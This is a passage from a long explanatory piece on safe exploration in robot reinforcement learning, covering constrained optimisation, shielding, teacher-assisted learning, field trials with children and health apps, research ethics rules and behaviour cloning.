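Experiments give only mixed support to Senft and colleagues' warning that a robot's errors do lasting damage. One reason is that people's opinion of a robot can differ from how they respond to its instructions.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a staged fire. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) says that in one version of this, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed toward an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participants had come in through. All 26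 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly.

Participants began to question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, but some still obeyed when it directed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Most participants in the fire experiment were students in a building run by researchers, so some may have trusted the researchers more than the robot.

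Other research has found a similar gap between people's opinions of a robot and their behaviour. Kumar and colleagues cite several experiments in which people rated faulty robots as less reliable and less trustworthy, but in one of them the errors did not affect how well people did the task, which included following the robot. Children may be just as obedient. Serholt's thesis also describes an experiment in which children built a LEGO house and followed a robot's instructions as fully as a teacher's. Those instructions were correct, so the experiment does not show what the children would have done with wrong ones. The children asked the teacher for help but not the robot, which suggests that a confused child might not tell a robot that anything is wrong.

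After a wrong action, a user may lose trust in the robot and refuse to continue, which ends the robot's data collection but also limits the harm. If the user still trusts the robot, they can make further mistakes by following its instructions. A program that counts obedience as success will then be rewarded for giving bad instructions.

### Mistakes that people don't mind

Many robot mistakes do no harm, and users may not even see them as mistakes. *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that researchers usually decide what counts as an error, but the people in the room may treat the same behaviour as entirely appropriate. If the food-web tutor encouraged a child only because it had picked that action at random, the child would have no reason to find this odd.

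Some mistakes make people like a robot more. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, summarises six years of research by a team under Manuel Giuliani. The team studied videos of more than a thousand situations in which a robot broke a social convention or had a technical failure, and found that people often smiled. In a separate experiment, participants liked a robot significantly more if it was programmed to make mistakes than if it worked perfectly. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people found a faulty robot more likeable and no less intelligent when its errors were unrelated to the task.

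These findings are compatible with the engineers' complaints and the Swedish pupils' frustration. A clumsy gesture may be endearing when it doesn't hinder the user, whereas a wrong hint prevents a child from finishing a task. This is plausible, but the studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it. People may also like a robot that isn't helping them much.

People might also stop finding a robot's mistakes funny. Most of the studies of robot failures in a 2018 review, *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, were controlled experiments, in which researchers can decide when and how often the robot fails. A robot that explores would keep making mistakes for as long as it was learning. A child who laughed at the food-web tutor's first few random actions might be tired of them by the end of the week.

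## Can limits on the robot's actions make exploration safe?

A robot can explore within limits on its actions. The simplest limits are permanent, such as a cap on its speed. Researchers have also developed limits that depend on the situation, so that a robot may move fast in an empty room but not beside a child. All of these methods require some knowledge of what is dangerous before the robot starts learning. Engineers often know this about a car or a robot arm, but they know much less about what is dangerous in a conversation with a child.

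### A limit on the average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer adds a second score, called the cost, which counts harm separately from the reward. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost at or below a limit d:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs of the same policy. With two scores, the designer doesn't have to decide how many correct answers would make up for one collision.

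Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this idea to policies that consist of large neural networks. Their program runs the current policy, predicts from the results how small changes would affect reward and cost, makes the best change that appears to respect the limit, and repeats. It kept to its limits in simulated walking tasks. They also proved how far a single update could overshoot in the worst case:

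expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change to the policy and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from making the next choice with the new policy instead of the old one, and has nothing to do with random actions. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the second term comes to about 14. A designer who set the limit at 0.1 would be guaranteed only that the expected cost stays within about 14.1. Real overshoots are usually much smaller, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods of this kind may break their limits while they are still learning.

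Even if the robot never exceeds the limit, it can treat one child badly, because the limit applies to an average over sessions. Suppose the food-web tutor incurs a cost of 1 each time it upsets a child, and the limit is an average of 0.1 per session. Over 100 sessions with 100 children, the tutor meets the limit whether it upsets ten children once each or one child ten times. If one in twenty children were unusually sensitive, the limit would also allow the tutor to upset each of them twice per session, provided it upset nobody else.

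Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that the cost of any single run goes over a threshold. They estimate this probability with Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean cost μ and the variance σ²:

P(cost ≥ threshold) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (threshold − μ)²)

The first two tutoring policies both average 0.1 upsets per session, but their variances are 0.09 and 0.99. With a threshold of two upsets per session, the formula puts the chance of crossing it at no more than 2.4% for the policy that spreads the upsets out and 21.5% for the one that concentrates them on one child. A designer who set a 5% limit could therefore use only the first policy. The formula is cautious, since the second policy actually crosses the threshold in 1% of sessions.

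Of the methods Tangri and Calliess tested in three simulated benchmark tasks, only theirs reliably kept to the chosen probability during training. But a probability of 1% still allows about ten bad sessions in a thousand, and the requirement doesn't limit how bad they can be.

A limit of zero would rule out individual harm, because costs can't be negative and so can't cancel out. But the program would have to know in advance which actions are harmless, and it normally learns about costs the way it learns about rewards, by experiencing them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) tested an older method that estimates the risk of an accident from past accidents. With a simulated helicopter, the method took about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk well enough to start choosing safer actions.

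### Checking each action against a rule

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and stops any that would break a safety rule. In the cliff-walking exercise, a shield could stop the random step over the edge.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to build a shield automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a rule. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the arm never moves while the gate is open". The shield works with any learning algorithm. In the experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most did better.

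*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to enforce such a rule. Masking removes unsafe actions before the robot chooses, replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and projection changes an unsafe choice to a similar action that is safe. Projection suits quantities like speed, because a robot about to move too fast can slow down to the permitted maximum. It is harder to apply to speech, because a tactless remark has no obvious nearest safe alternative.

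When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the shield needs probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid where an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. The software writes out a model of the grid, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, a few violations remained. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

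Small risks can add up over a session. If each of the tutor's 120 decisions carried a 0.1% risk of upsetting the child, the chance of at least one upset would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. At 1% per decision, it would be 70%.

The software could write the model of the grid automatically because the grid is a computer program, but nobody can produce a model of a child this way. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, and this need is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state.

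Newer shields need less exact knowledge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each exact set of probabilities with a range of possible ones, and proves that within those ranges the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The proof doesn't cover a child whose reactions fall outside the ranges. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities from the learner's own experience, and its experiments count the unsafe episodes that occur during learning. By default, the method updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an episode were a ten-minute tutoring session, the first update would come after about 167 hours with children.

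An engineer could give the food-web tutor a simple rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as no praise for five seconds after an animal dies. This rule would have failed in the minute of tutoring that Senft and colleagues published, because the program proposed its badly timed praise 2.7 seconds before the bird died. A rule against praise while any animal is close to death might have worked, but the animals lose energy all the time, so it could also block praise that a child has earned.

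### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Another approach starts with a cautious policy that people already trust and lets the robot depart from it when the risk seems low enough. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls the cautious policy a prior. It can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it doesn't have to be very good at the task.

As the robot acts, the program learns a model of how the robot's actions change the state. The model consists of several neural networks, and the program treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Before each new action, the program adds up the cost so far, the further cost it predicts if the robot takes the action and then returns to the prior, and a penalty for uncertainty. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the new action. Otherwise, it follows the prior.

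For example, suppose the budget is 1, the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.3, and the program predicts another 0.2. In an unfamiliar area, the penalty for uncertainty might be 0.6. The total is then 1.1, so the prior takes over. With more data, the penalty might fall to 0.1 and the total to 0.6, and the robot could go ahead. (This leaves out the discounting of later costs.)

The program also practises inside its learned model, where each attempt ends as soon as the prior would take over. It scores that ending by the prior's expected reward from that point, which is modest, so it learns to prefer better routes that it can complete within the budget. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect the data it needs to widen the range of permitted actions.

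Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward and always stayed within its cost limit. This is good evidence that a real machine can improve through exploration while staying within a limit, at least when engineers can measure the cost.

Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty with a program that draws several possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it would meet the cost limit in all of them. As the program adjusts the models to fit new data, more policies pass this test. In two simulated tasks, the method kept to the limit, while a version that checked only the average model did not. They also tried it on a race car, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed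 safe in three training runs.

Both methods need prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that without it, nobody can certify any policy as safe. They assume a rough model of the environment, a limit on how wrong it can be, and at least one policy that is safe in every version of the environment within that limit. The proof by Wendl and colleagues makes similar assumptions and also requires a known maximum for how sharply the outcome and the cost can change between similar situations. This last assumption is reasonable for a car's steering over short distances, but it may fail with a child, who might put up with a third reminder of the rules and burst into tears at the fourth.

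The tutor's safe policy is also hard to define. A silent robot can't embarrass anyone with a remark, but a child who is stuck may give up without help. A script that teachers have written and tested would be better, but returning to it helps only if it happens in time. The car can turn back to its cautious route before it reaches the tyres, whereas the tutor would have to predict that a remark will hurt before making it.

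Both methods limit the expected harm, so they still allow individual harms as long as the average is acceptable. They also rely on resetting the robot between attempts, which is harder for a robot that works with a child than for a car. Vignola and colleagues add that their method can find only policies it can reach through a series of safe changes. For example, a robot tutor might work well if it commented often or if it spoke only when asked, but confuse children if it did something in between. A robot that started with one approach might then never discover the other.

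### Calling on a teacher in unfamiliar states

A robot can also handle uncertainty by asking for help. García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), hands control to a teacher whenever the robot reaches a state unlike any in its memory. The teachers they used were automatic controllers, safe but far from optimal.

In the first stage, the program learns to imitate the teacher. It stores states with the teacher's action in each, and treats a new state as known if it is close enough to a stored one. The cut-off is the average distance between consecutive states while the teacher is in control. In a known state, the robot repeats the stored action. Otherwise, the teacher acts and the program adds the example to its memory.

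In the second stage, the program adds small random changes to the actions it takes in known states. If a change leads to an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the robot is back in a known one. The program learns only from attempts that score close to the best one so far. In known states, it adopts a changed action only if the result was better than expected.

The size of the random changes determines the risk. García and Fernández write that PI-SRL is completely safe only if it stops after the first stage, but then the robot can't improve. They tested this trade-off with a simulated car learning to park. The teacher always took the long way around an obstacle. With small random changes, the car had no collisions and did slightly better than the policy it had copied. With changes a hundred times as large, it found a shorter route and earned the highest reward, but crashed in an average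 of 78.8 out of 500 trials, or nearly one in six. Increasing the changes another tenfold caused more crashes and lowered the reward.

A safe policy can also become unsafe if the environment changes. When García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering after the first stage, the car kept crashing even with exploration turned off. A robot tutor's policy could fail in the same way if it learned from cheerful children in the morning and then worked with tired ones.

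PI-SRL would also have trouble recognising unfamiliar situations in the food-web game, because it measures the straight-line distance between two states, which gives all 210 numbers in a state equal weight. Two states that differ only by 0.3 in the energy of one dying bird are 0.3 apart. Two states that differ by a trivial 0.03 in every number are 0.03 × √210, or about 0.43, apart. PI-SRL would treat the second pair as less alike, even though whether praise is appropriate may depend on the bird's energy.

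*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a method loosely based on how people raise children. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses, picks two possible actions and asks its "parent" which is better. The parent can reject both. The probability of asking is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in the same surroundings. After three earlier questions, an agent with p = 0.5 asks one time in eight, while a more careful agent with p = 0.99 still asks 97% of the time. The agent learns directly from the answers and doesn't have to experiment to find out which actions bring a reward.

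Frye and Feige compared several versions of a learning agent in a small grid where the agent dies if it steps into water. They trained each version 1,000 times and counted the deaths before it learned the best policy. An agent using ordinary reinforcement learning died an average of 2,300 times. One that learned only from the parent's preferences between recordings of its past actions died 47 times. With p = 0.5, the agent could also ask before acting and died 15 times. With p = 0.99, it died 0.6 times on average and asked the parent 49 questions.

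The agent can also surpass its parent. Frye and Feige had the agent show the parent longer and longer clips of its behaviour, so the parent could prefer a better result without understanding the strategy behind it. In a simulated garden, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per episode. The agent came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five.

These results show how much harm a few well-timed questions can prevent when the answers are reliable. The parent in the experiments was a program that gave perfect answers, and the agent had only four moves. Frye and Feige intended the method for situations where people already understand the dangers. The method may suit tutoring well, since a teacher often knows what would embarrass a pupil even if she can't write a rule for it.

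Time is a bigger problem. The grid doesn't change until the parent answers, but in the food-web game a question about praise could be out of date in less than three seconds. The robot also asks only when it notices an unfamiliar situation, so a tutor that has praised a child fifty times would have little reason to ask before doing so again, even if the child is sick of hearing it. The proofs for learners that ask for help don't remove the need to recognise when help is necessary.

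### Harm that no sensor can measure

Engineers can measure distance, speed and force and set limits on them, so these methods are most useful for preventing physical injury. The food-web tutor is more likely to confuse, embarrass or annoy a child than to injure one. No sensor measures embarrassment directly, and people don't agree on how heavily to penalize the robot for causing it.

Gu and colleagues make a similar distinction. A program can detect that a car has hit another vehicle, but a person has to judge whether the car should have cut into a queue. They note that most conventional methods for safe robot learning involve no interaction with people. They also warn that researchers often overlook that people may give a robot wrong information about safety. The scheduled ratings in Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment are a reason to take this warning seriously.

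A designer could use a substitute measure, such as a camera that detects signs of distress. If the camera detects only half of the times a child gets upset, a tutor limited to 0.1 upsets per session could cause 0.2 and still appear to meet the limit. Learning could make this worse, because the tutor would be penalized only for the kinds of upset that the camera detects. A child who goes quiet out of embarrassment might look like one who is concentrating.

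Even with better sensors, the designer would still have to decide what counts as harm. One teacher may consider it humiliating to correct a child in front of a classmate, while another does it every day. If the designer defines harm poorly, a proof that the tutor keeps it below a set limit is of little use.

Simple limits can still help. A designer can remove remarks that would always be wrong, cap the number of prompts per minute, and stop the robot from moving an animal that the child is holding. These rules would prevent some bad actions from the first session on, without a model of the child's feelings. But they aren't enough for the robot to decide whether this child needs praise, a hint or silence right now. For that decision, the designer could have a person check every action before the robot carries it out, or train a blocker, a program that copies the person's decisions about which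 actions to stop.

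## What happened when reinforcement learning was run on real people?

Despite these difficulties, several research teams have let robots and phone apps learn by trial and error with children and patients. Some programs did better than a fixed alternative, although few finished learning. All the programs chose from a short list of options that people had prepared.

### Robots in preschools and homes

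Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues tested a teddy-bear-sized robot in three American preschool classrooms (*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, 2016). Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which a cartoon toucan taught them Spanish words, with the robot as a teammate. After each task, the robot chose one of seven options, including excitement, laughter, frustration, a yawn and no response. The 24 possible states were based on the child's facial expression, whether the child was using the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. The reward depended on how happy and how engaged the child looked, as measured by a commercial face-reading program.

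The robot learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best action next, whereas SARSA uses the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next, even if that action is random. In the cliff-walking exercise, SARSA learns a safer route further from the edge because its estimates reflect the risk that a random step will lead to a fall. The classroom robot explored a great deal, choosing actions at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% in the remaining five.

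A robot of the same type told stories to children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019), treated each sentence as an action and sorted sentences into six kinds, by whether they contained a word new to the child and whether their grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The robot actually chose whole books, using Q-learning to estimate which mixture of sentences would suit the child. The exploration setting fell from 0.7 in the first session to 0.2 by the fifth, but every choice came from a library of 81 picture books that literacy experts had selected. Half of the reward was for engagement and half for the language the child used when retelling the story. They included engagement so that the program wouldn't always choose the hardest book.

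In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) put robots in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for an average of 41 days. The robot offered ten games, mostly about mathematics, with five levels of difficulty and four levels of help, from a reminder of the task to nearly giving the answer. Q-learning adjusted the difficulty and help for each child, starting from a model of how 31 preschoolers had done in an earlier study. If a child made more than five mistakes, the robot moved on to another game. Families could switch the robot off at any time.

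### Did the learning help?

The best evidence that reinforcement learning helped comes from the storytelling robot. Park and colleagues compared 22 children whose robot learned from them with 22 whose robot followed a fixed sequence of books and 23 who had no robot. They tested the children on 25 unfamiliar words, offering four pictures for each, so a child who guessed would get about 75% wrong. By the end, children with the learning robot got 51% wrong, compared with 61% for those with the fixed robot and 75% for those with none. The difference between the two robot groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

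It is less clear whether reinforcement learning was responsible. After each retelling, the program also updated its record of the words and grammar the child knew and re-sorted the sentences to match, while the fixed robot did not adapt at all. A simple rule, such as choosing a book slightly above the child's level, might have worked as well. The program had also not finished learning. It collected about 423 examples per child to cover 120 combinations of state and action, an average of about 3.5 each.

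The results for the Spanish tutor are harder to interpret. Gordon and colleagues analysed only 18 of the 34 children who enrolled, nine with a learning robot and nine with a robot that never changed its policy. They left out children who completed fewer than three sessions or did not understand the robot's English. Positive mood, as measured by face-reading software, rose by 7 points between the first and last sessions with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.025), but the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone.

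The fixed robot may have been easy to beat. It mirrored the child's mood, with a bias toward negative responses when the child was wrong or not paying attention. A robot that learned nothing could have done better just by varying its responses more, and Gordon and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no group with a fully random robot. This is plausible because Baraka and colleagues' random prompts did no worse than planned ones with autistic children, and Clabaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that had learned from a 15-minute interaction did no better than one that chose its empathetic responses at random.

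The home robot study had no control group. Clabaugh and colleagues explain that autistic children differ so much that researchers usually compare each child's results before and after. On a standard test where the average is about 100, the children gained around 7 points in both arithmetic and mathematical reasoning. But they were also receiving full-time education and therapy, and they may have benefited from having taken the test before. The children improved whether or not the robot had settled on a suitable difficulty for them, so the games themselves may have helped more than the robot's learning program did.

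In the home study, the difficulty setting began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions. The level of help settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help.

### What exploring cost the children

Gordon and colleagues measured the children's expressions in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's gestures. The children's mood dropped sharply after the robot acted sad. After it yawned, they became less engaged, although their mood improved. Two of the robot's seven responses were negative, so in the first session about 21% of its responses (0.75 × 2/7) would have been random displays of frustration or tiredness. The harm was mild, and the fixed robot acted gloomy too, but the designers had not restricted the learning robot to pleasant actions.

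The home robot's mistakes were less visible. Among the seven children for whom Clabaugh and colleagues had usable video, those who needed easier games tended to be less engaged (a rank correlation of 0.84 between suitable difficulty and engagement). The researchers suggest that these children had to play many games that were too hard before the program adjusted. Children who struggle with mathematics may also be less attentive for other reasons, and seven children are too few to establish the cause. If the researchers are right, exploration was hardest on the children furthest from the program's starting assumptions, a difference that an average over all 17 children would not show.

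### Prompts on a phone

Health apps can collect many more decisions than a robot can. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes three apps that use reinforcement learning, and in each the program chooses only whether to send a prompt. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. MiWaves decides twice a day whether to send advice about cannabis use, and Oralytics decides twice a day whether to encourage people to brush their teeth.

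The apps make this choice partly at random, so researchers can compare the same person's behaviour with and without a prompt. This design is called a micro-randomised trial. Designers usually keep the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1, so that the app continues to try both options in every situation. This preserves the comparison, but it also means that someone who never benefits from prompts will keep receiving them. If the minimum probability were 20%, that person would receive at least 28 prompts on average over 140 decisions.

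*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each used Oralytics for 70 days. A software fault spoiled the data of seven people, leaving about 10,000 decisions from the other 72.

Oralytics explores with a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. Suppose the data suggest that a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds in that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the prompt helps is about 69%, so the app would send it 69% of the time. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 2.5 seconds, the app would send it 98% of the time. The app therefore explores less as it becomes more certain. Trella and colleagues used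 a smoother version of this rule, partly to make the trial easier to replicate.

The brushing trial also used one policy that learned from everyone's data, whereas the robots in the preschools and homes learned a separate policy for each child. In simulations based on the trial, the shared policy produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for separate policies. This difference is too small to affect dental health, but it suggests that 140 decisions were too few for a separate policy to gain much from personalisation.

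The researchers took several precautions. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, they drew on an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that they also piloted the program with ten people before the main trial. The program's measure of good brushing subtracts any time spent pressing too hard. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) adds that the measure stops counting at 180 seconds so that the program won't encourage people to brush too much.

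The program also had backup plans for technical failures. When its server went down for two days in November 2023 and again in January 2024, participants' phones kept using the last schedule they had received. On three other occasions, the program could not read its database and was set to choose each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss. This backup is sensible only because both options are acceptable. It would be a poor choice for the food-web tutor, which has 655 actions to choose from.

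To test whether the program had learned anything, Trella and colleagues built a simulation of the participants in which prompts had no effect in one type of situation, and ran the trial in it 500 times. If the real program's estimates looked like the simulated ones, its apparent learning was probably luck.

The researchers did this for 16 situations. The program had learned that a prompt helps in the evening if someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and hasn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt doesn't help in the morning if someone has been brushing almost as long as dentists recommend, has received more prompts and has opened the app the day before. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing, the estimates had risen steadily during the trial, but the simulations without any effect produced much the same pattern. Without this check,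 the researchers could have mistaken chance for learning. The robot studies did not include a comparable check.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that the trial can't show how Oralytics compares with having no app, since everyone received it. Trella and colleagues left the effect on health to a separate analysis and planned a randomised controlled trial for 2025. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses data from the first trial to study another problem. Oralytics sent prompts an hour before people said they usually brushed, but the times they reported can drift from the times they actually brush. The program could learn whether to send a prompt but not when, so it could not correct this.

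### Small studies, often with practice first

The robot studies described here are large by the standards of the field. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback, such as ratings and corrections. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. They list ten of these as pilot studies with fewer than 25 people and five as larger studies whose participants did not represent the intended users. Long studies are also rare. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only 5 of 96 studies of people and robots had more than one session per person.

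Many of the robots had also trained before they interacted with people. Coroiu and colleagues cite eight of the 20 studies as examples, including trial and error in simulation and practice with synthetic human feedback. They conclude that human feedback alone can't directly produce a good policy. Much of a robot's success in such a study may therefore come from earlier training.

In *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (2024), Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues used recorded sessions to build models that predict how well a person will do in a memory game and how engaged they will be. A robot practised on these models and then played the game with six adults. Policies learned with a supervisor who corrected actions in advance seemed to do best, but the researchers say they need a much larger study to confirm this.

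Akalin and Loutfi found that most research on reinforcement learning for social robots relies on simulation for training and testing. They also report that safety limits get little attention, because researchers usually test the robots in a laboratory and can step in if something goes wrong. The robot's safety then depends partly on the researcher, who is not part of the published algorithm and would not be there when a family used the robot at home.

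### Permission to experiment

Researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to test a learning robot on people. Such boards approved the studies of the storytelling robot, the home robot and Oralytics. Parents or guardians gave consent in all three robot studies.

American federal rules give children extra protection, based mainly on whether a study poses minimal risk. This means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than that of ordinary daily life or routine examinations. A board can approve such a study if a parent gives permission and the child, if old enough, agrees. For a riskier study, the board generally must find that the child is likely to benefit directly, or that the risk is only slightly above minimal and the study will produce important knowledge about the child's condition.

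A robot that chooses among picture books would almost certainly count as minimal risk, because children ordinarily encounter dull or difficult stories. The food-web tutor would probably qualify as well, even if it explored. The standard therefore rules out dangerous experiments but allows many annoying or unhelpful ones. It applies to research, so it doesn't limit how much a company's product may experiment on customers.

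The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the Oralytics trial, also required the researchers to register its design in advance, including the learning algorithm. Trella and colleagues therefore wanted the program to run without improvised changes, so that others could tell exactly what the participants had received. This requirement suits a program that chooses between two harmless options, but it is harder to meet when a teacher can overrule the robot whenever she sees fit, unless the researchers register her role as part of the method.

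The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts most testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that assess what students have learned and use the results to steer their learning. To test such a system in a school, outside a supervised scheme known as a regulatory sandbox, a company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. The company also needs informed consent and must let people withdraw at any time. The test can run for six months, which may be extended by another six.

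The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It can easily withdraw a book recommendation before the child opens the book, but undoing a robot's tactless remark is much harder.

Another part of the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Gordon's and Park's robots both used face-reading software to calculate the reward. A research project might be exempt, but a company that sold a similar robot to European schools would probably need a different reward. The ban has applied since February 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them. Anyone planning a test would need to check which dates apply.

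### Does exploration need a small menu of harmless actions?

These studies suggest that exploration succeeds when a robot has only a few actions and someone has already judged them harmless. The apps chose between two options and the robots among four to seven, and people had prepared the content in advance. Akalin and Loutfi also describe a robot with six ways to interrupt someone reading, such as waving an arm or calling the person's name. It settled on a policy after two hours of interaction.

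A robot with only a few actions to choose from may still not finish learning. The Spanish tutor and the storytelling robot didn't settle on a policy, and neither did Ruan and colleagues' on-screen tutor, which had only four actions. The number of states matters as well. The Spanish tutor had seven actions and 24 states, which gave it 168 combinations to learn about from sessions of only a few minutes each. It could still do better than a poor fixed policy, so a robot can be useful before it has finished learning.

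It is also hard to tell in advance whether an action is harmless. A hard mathematics game does a child no harm, but a long series of them may make the child give up on the robot. Similarly, 140 useless toothbrushing prompts might lead someone to ignore the app, though a single one is at worst a slight nuisance. Designers have to consider the action itself, who will receive it and how often.

How much harm the program can do depends on which actions it can choose, while the number of actions seems to matter mainly for how much data it needs. The CK-12 website had thousands of actions and could still explore safely, because experts had written all the hints. A robot with only two actions would be dangerous if one of them was pushing a child. None of these studies tested a large set of unchecked actions on children, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. The studies show that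 exploration can work when the actions are carefully chosen, but not how badly it would go if they weren't.

Limiting the food-web tutor to encouraging the child, repeating the rules or staying silent would have let it explore with little risk, and it might have learned something useful within a few weeks. But it could not have pointed at a hungry animal or moved the mouse toward the wheat. Those actions can help a child who is stuck, but they can also spoil the game for one who is about to work out the answer.

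## How does a robot learn under a supervising teacher?

The simplest way for a robot to learn from a teacher is to copy recordings of what she did. Engineers call this behaviour cloning. They store the state and the teacher's action at each moment, then train a program to predict the action from the state. The robot needs no reward and doesn't experiment on anyone while it learns. But once it starts to act, it can get into situations the teacher never showed it, and she isn't there to correct it. SPARC, the method behind the food-web tutor, keeps the teacher present, so the robot learns from her examples and vetoes while it works with a child.

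### How a copy drifts

In a common form of behaviour cloning, the program gives each possible action a probability. The penalty during training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the teacher took. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Training adjusts the program to make the total penalty as small as possible.

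Demonstrations can convey things that are hard to put into a rule or a reward, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey also reports that robots trained on recorded human demonstrations have learned tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not solve. But it warns that a program can predict the recorded actions well and still fail when it controls the robot, because success depends on whether the recordings cover the states the robot will reach.

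Suppose a teacher always steps in before any animal in the food-web game is close to starving. Her recordings then contain almost no states in which two animals are dying. A robot trained on them misses one prompt, two animals weaken, and the child starts dragging things around at random. The robot has no examples of this, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong, which takes the game even further from what it was trained on. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem, called compounding errors. Some engineers try to reduce it by having the robot make several movements per decision, which leaves fewer chances for error. This is reasonable for a robot arm, but a tutor that had already chosen its next eight remarks couldn't respond to the child.

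### How fast the errors add up

A well-known formula limits how bad the drift can get. Suppose each decision can cost between 0 and 1, a session has T decisions, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that she visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the teacher + T²ε

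One factor of T comes from the T chances the robot has to make its first mistake, and the other from the worst case, in which everything after that mistake goes wrong too.

The food-web tutor makes about 120 decisions in a ten-minute session. If it disagreed with the teacher once in a thousand decisions and its mistakes didn't affect what happened next, it would average 0.12 mistakes per session. The formula's upper limit is 120² × 0.001 = 14.4 extra mistakes. At one disagreement in a hundred, the limit rises to 144, which rules nothing out because the session has only about 120 decisions.

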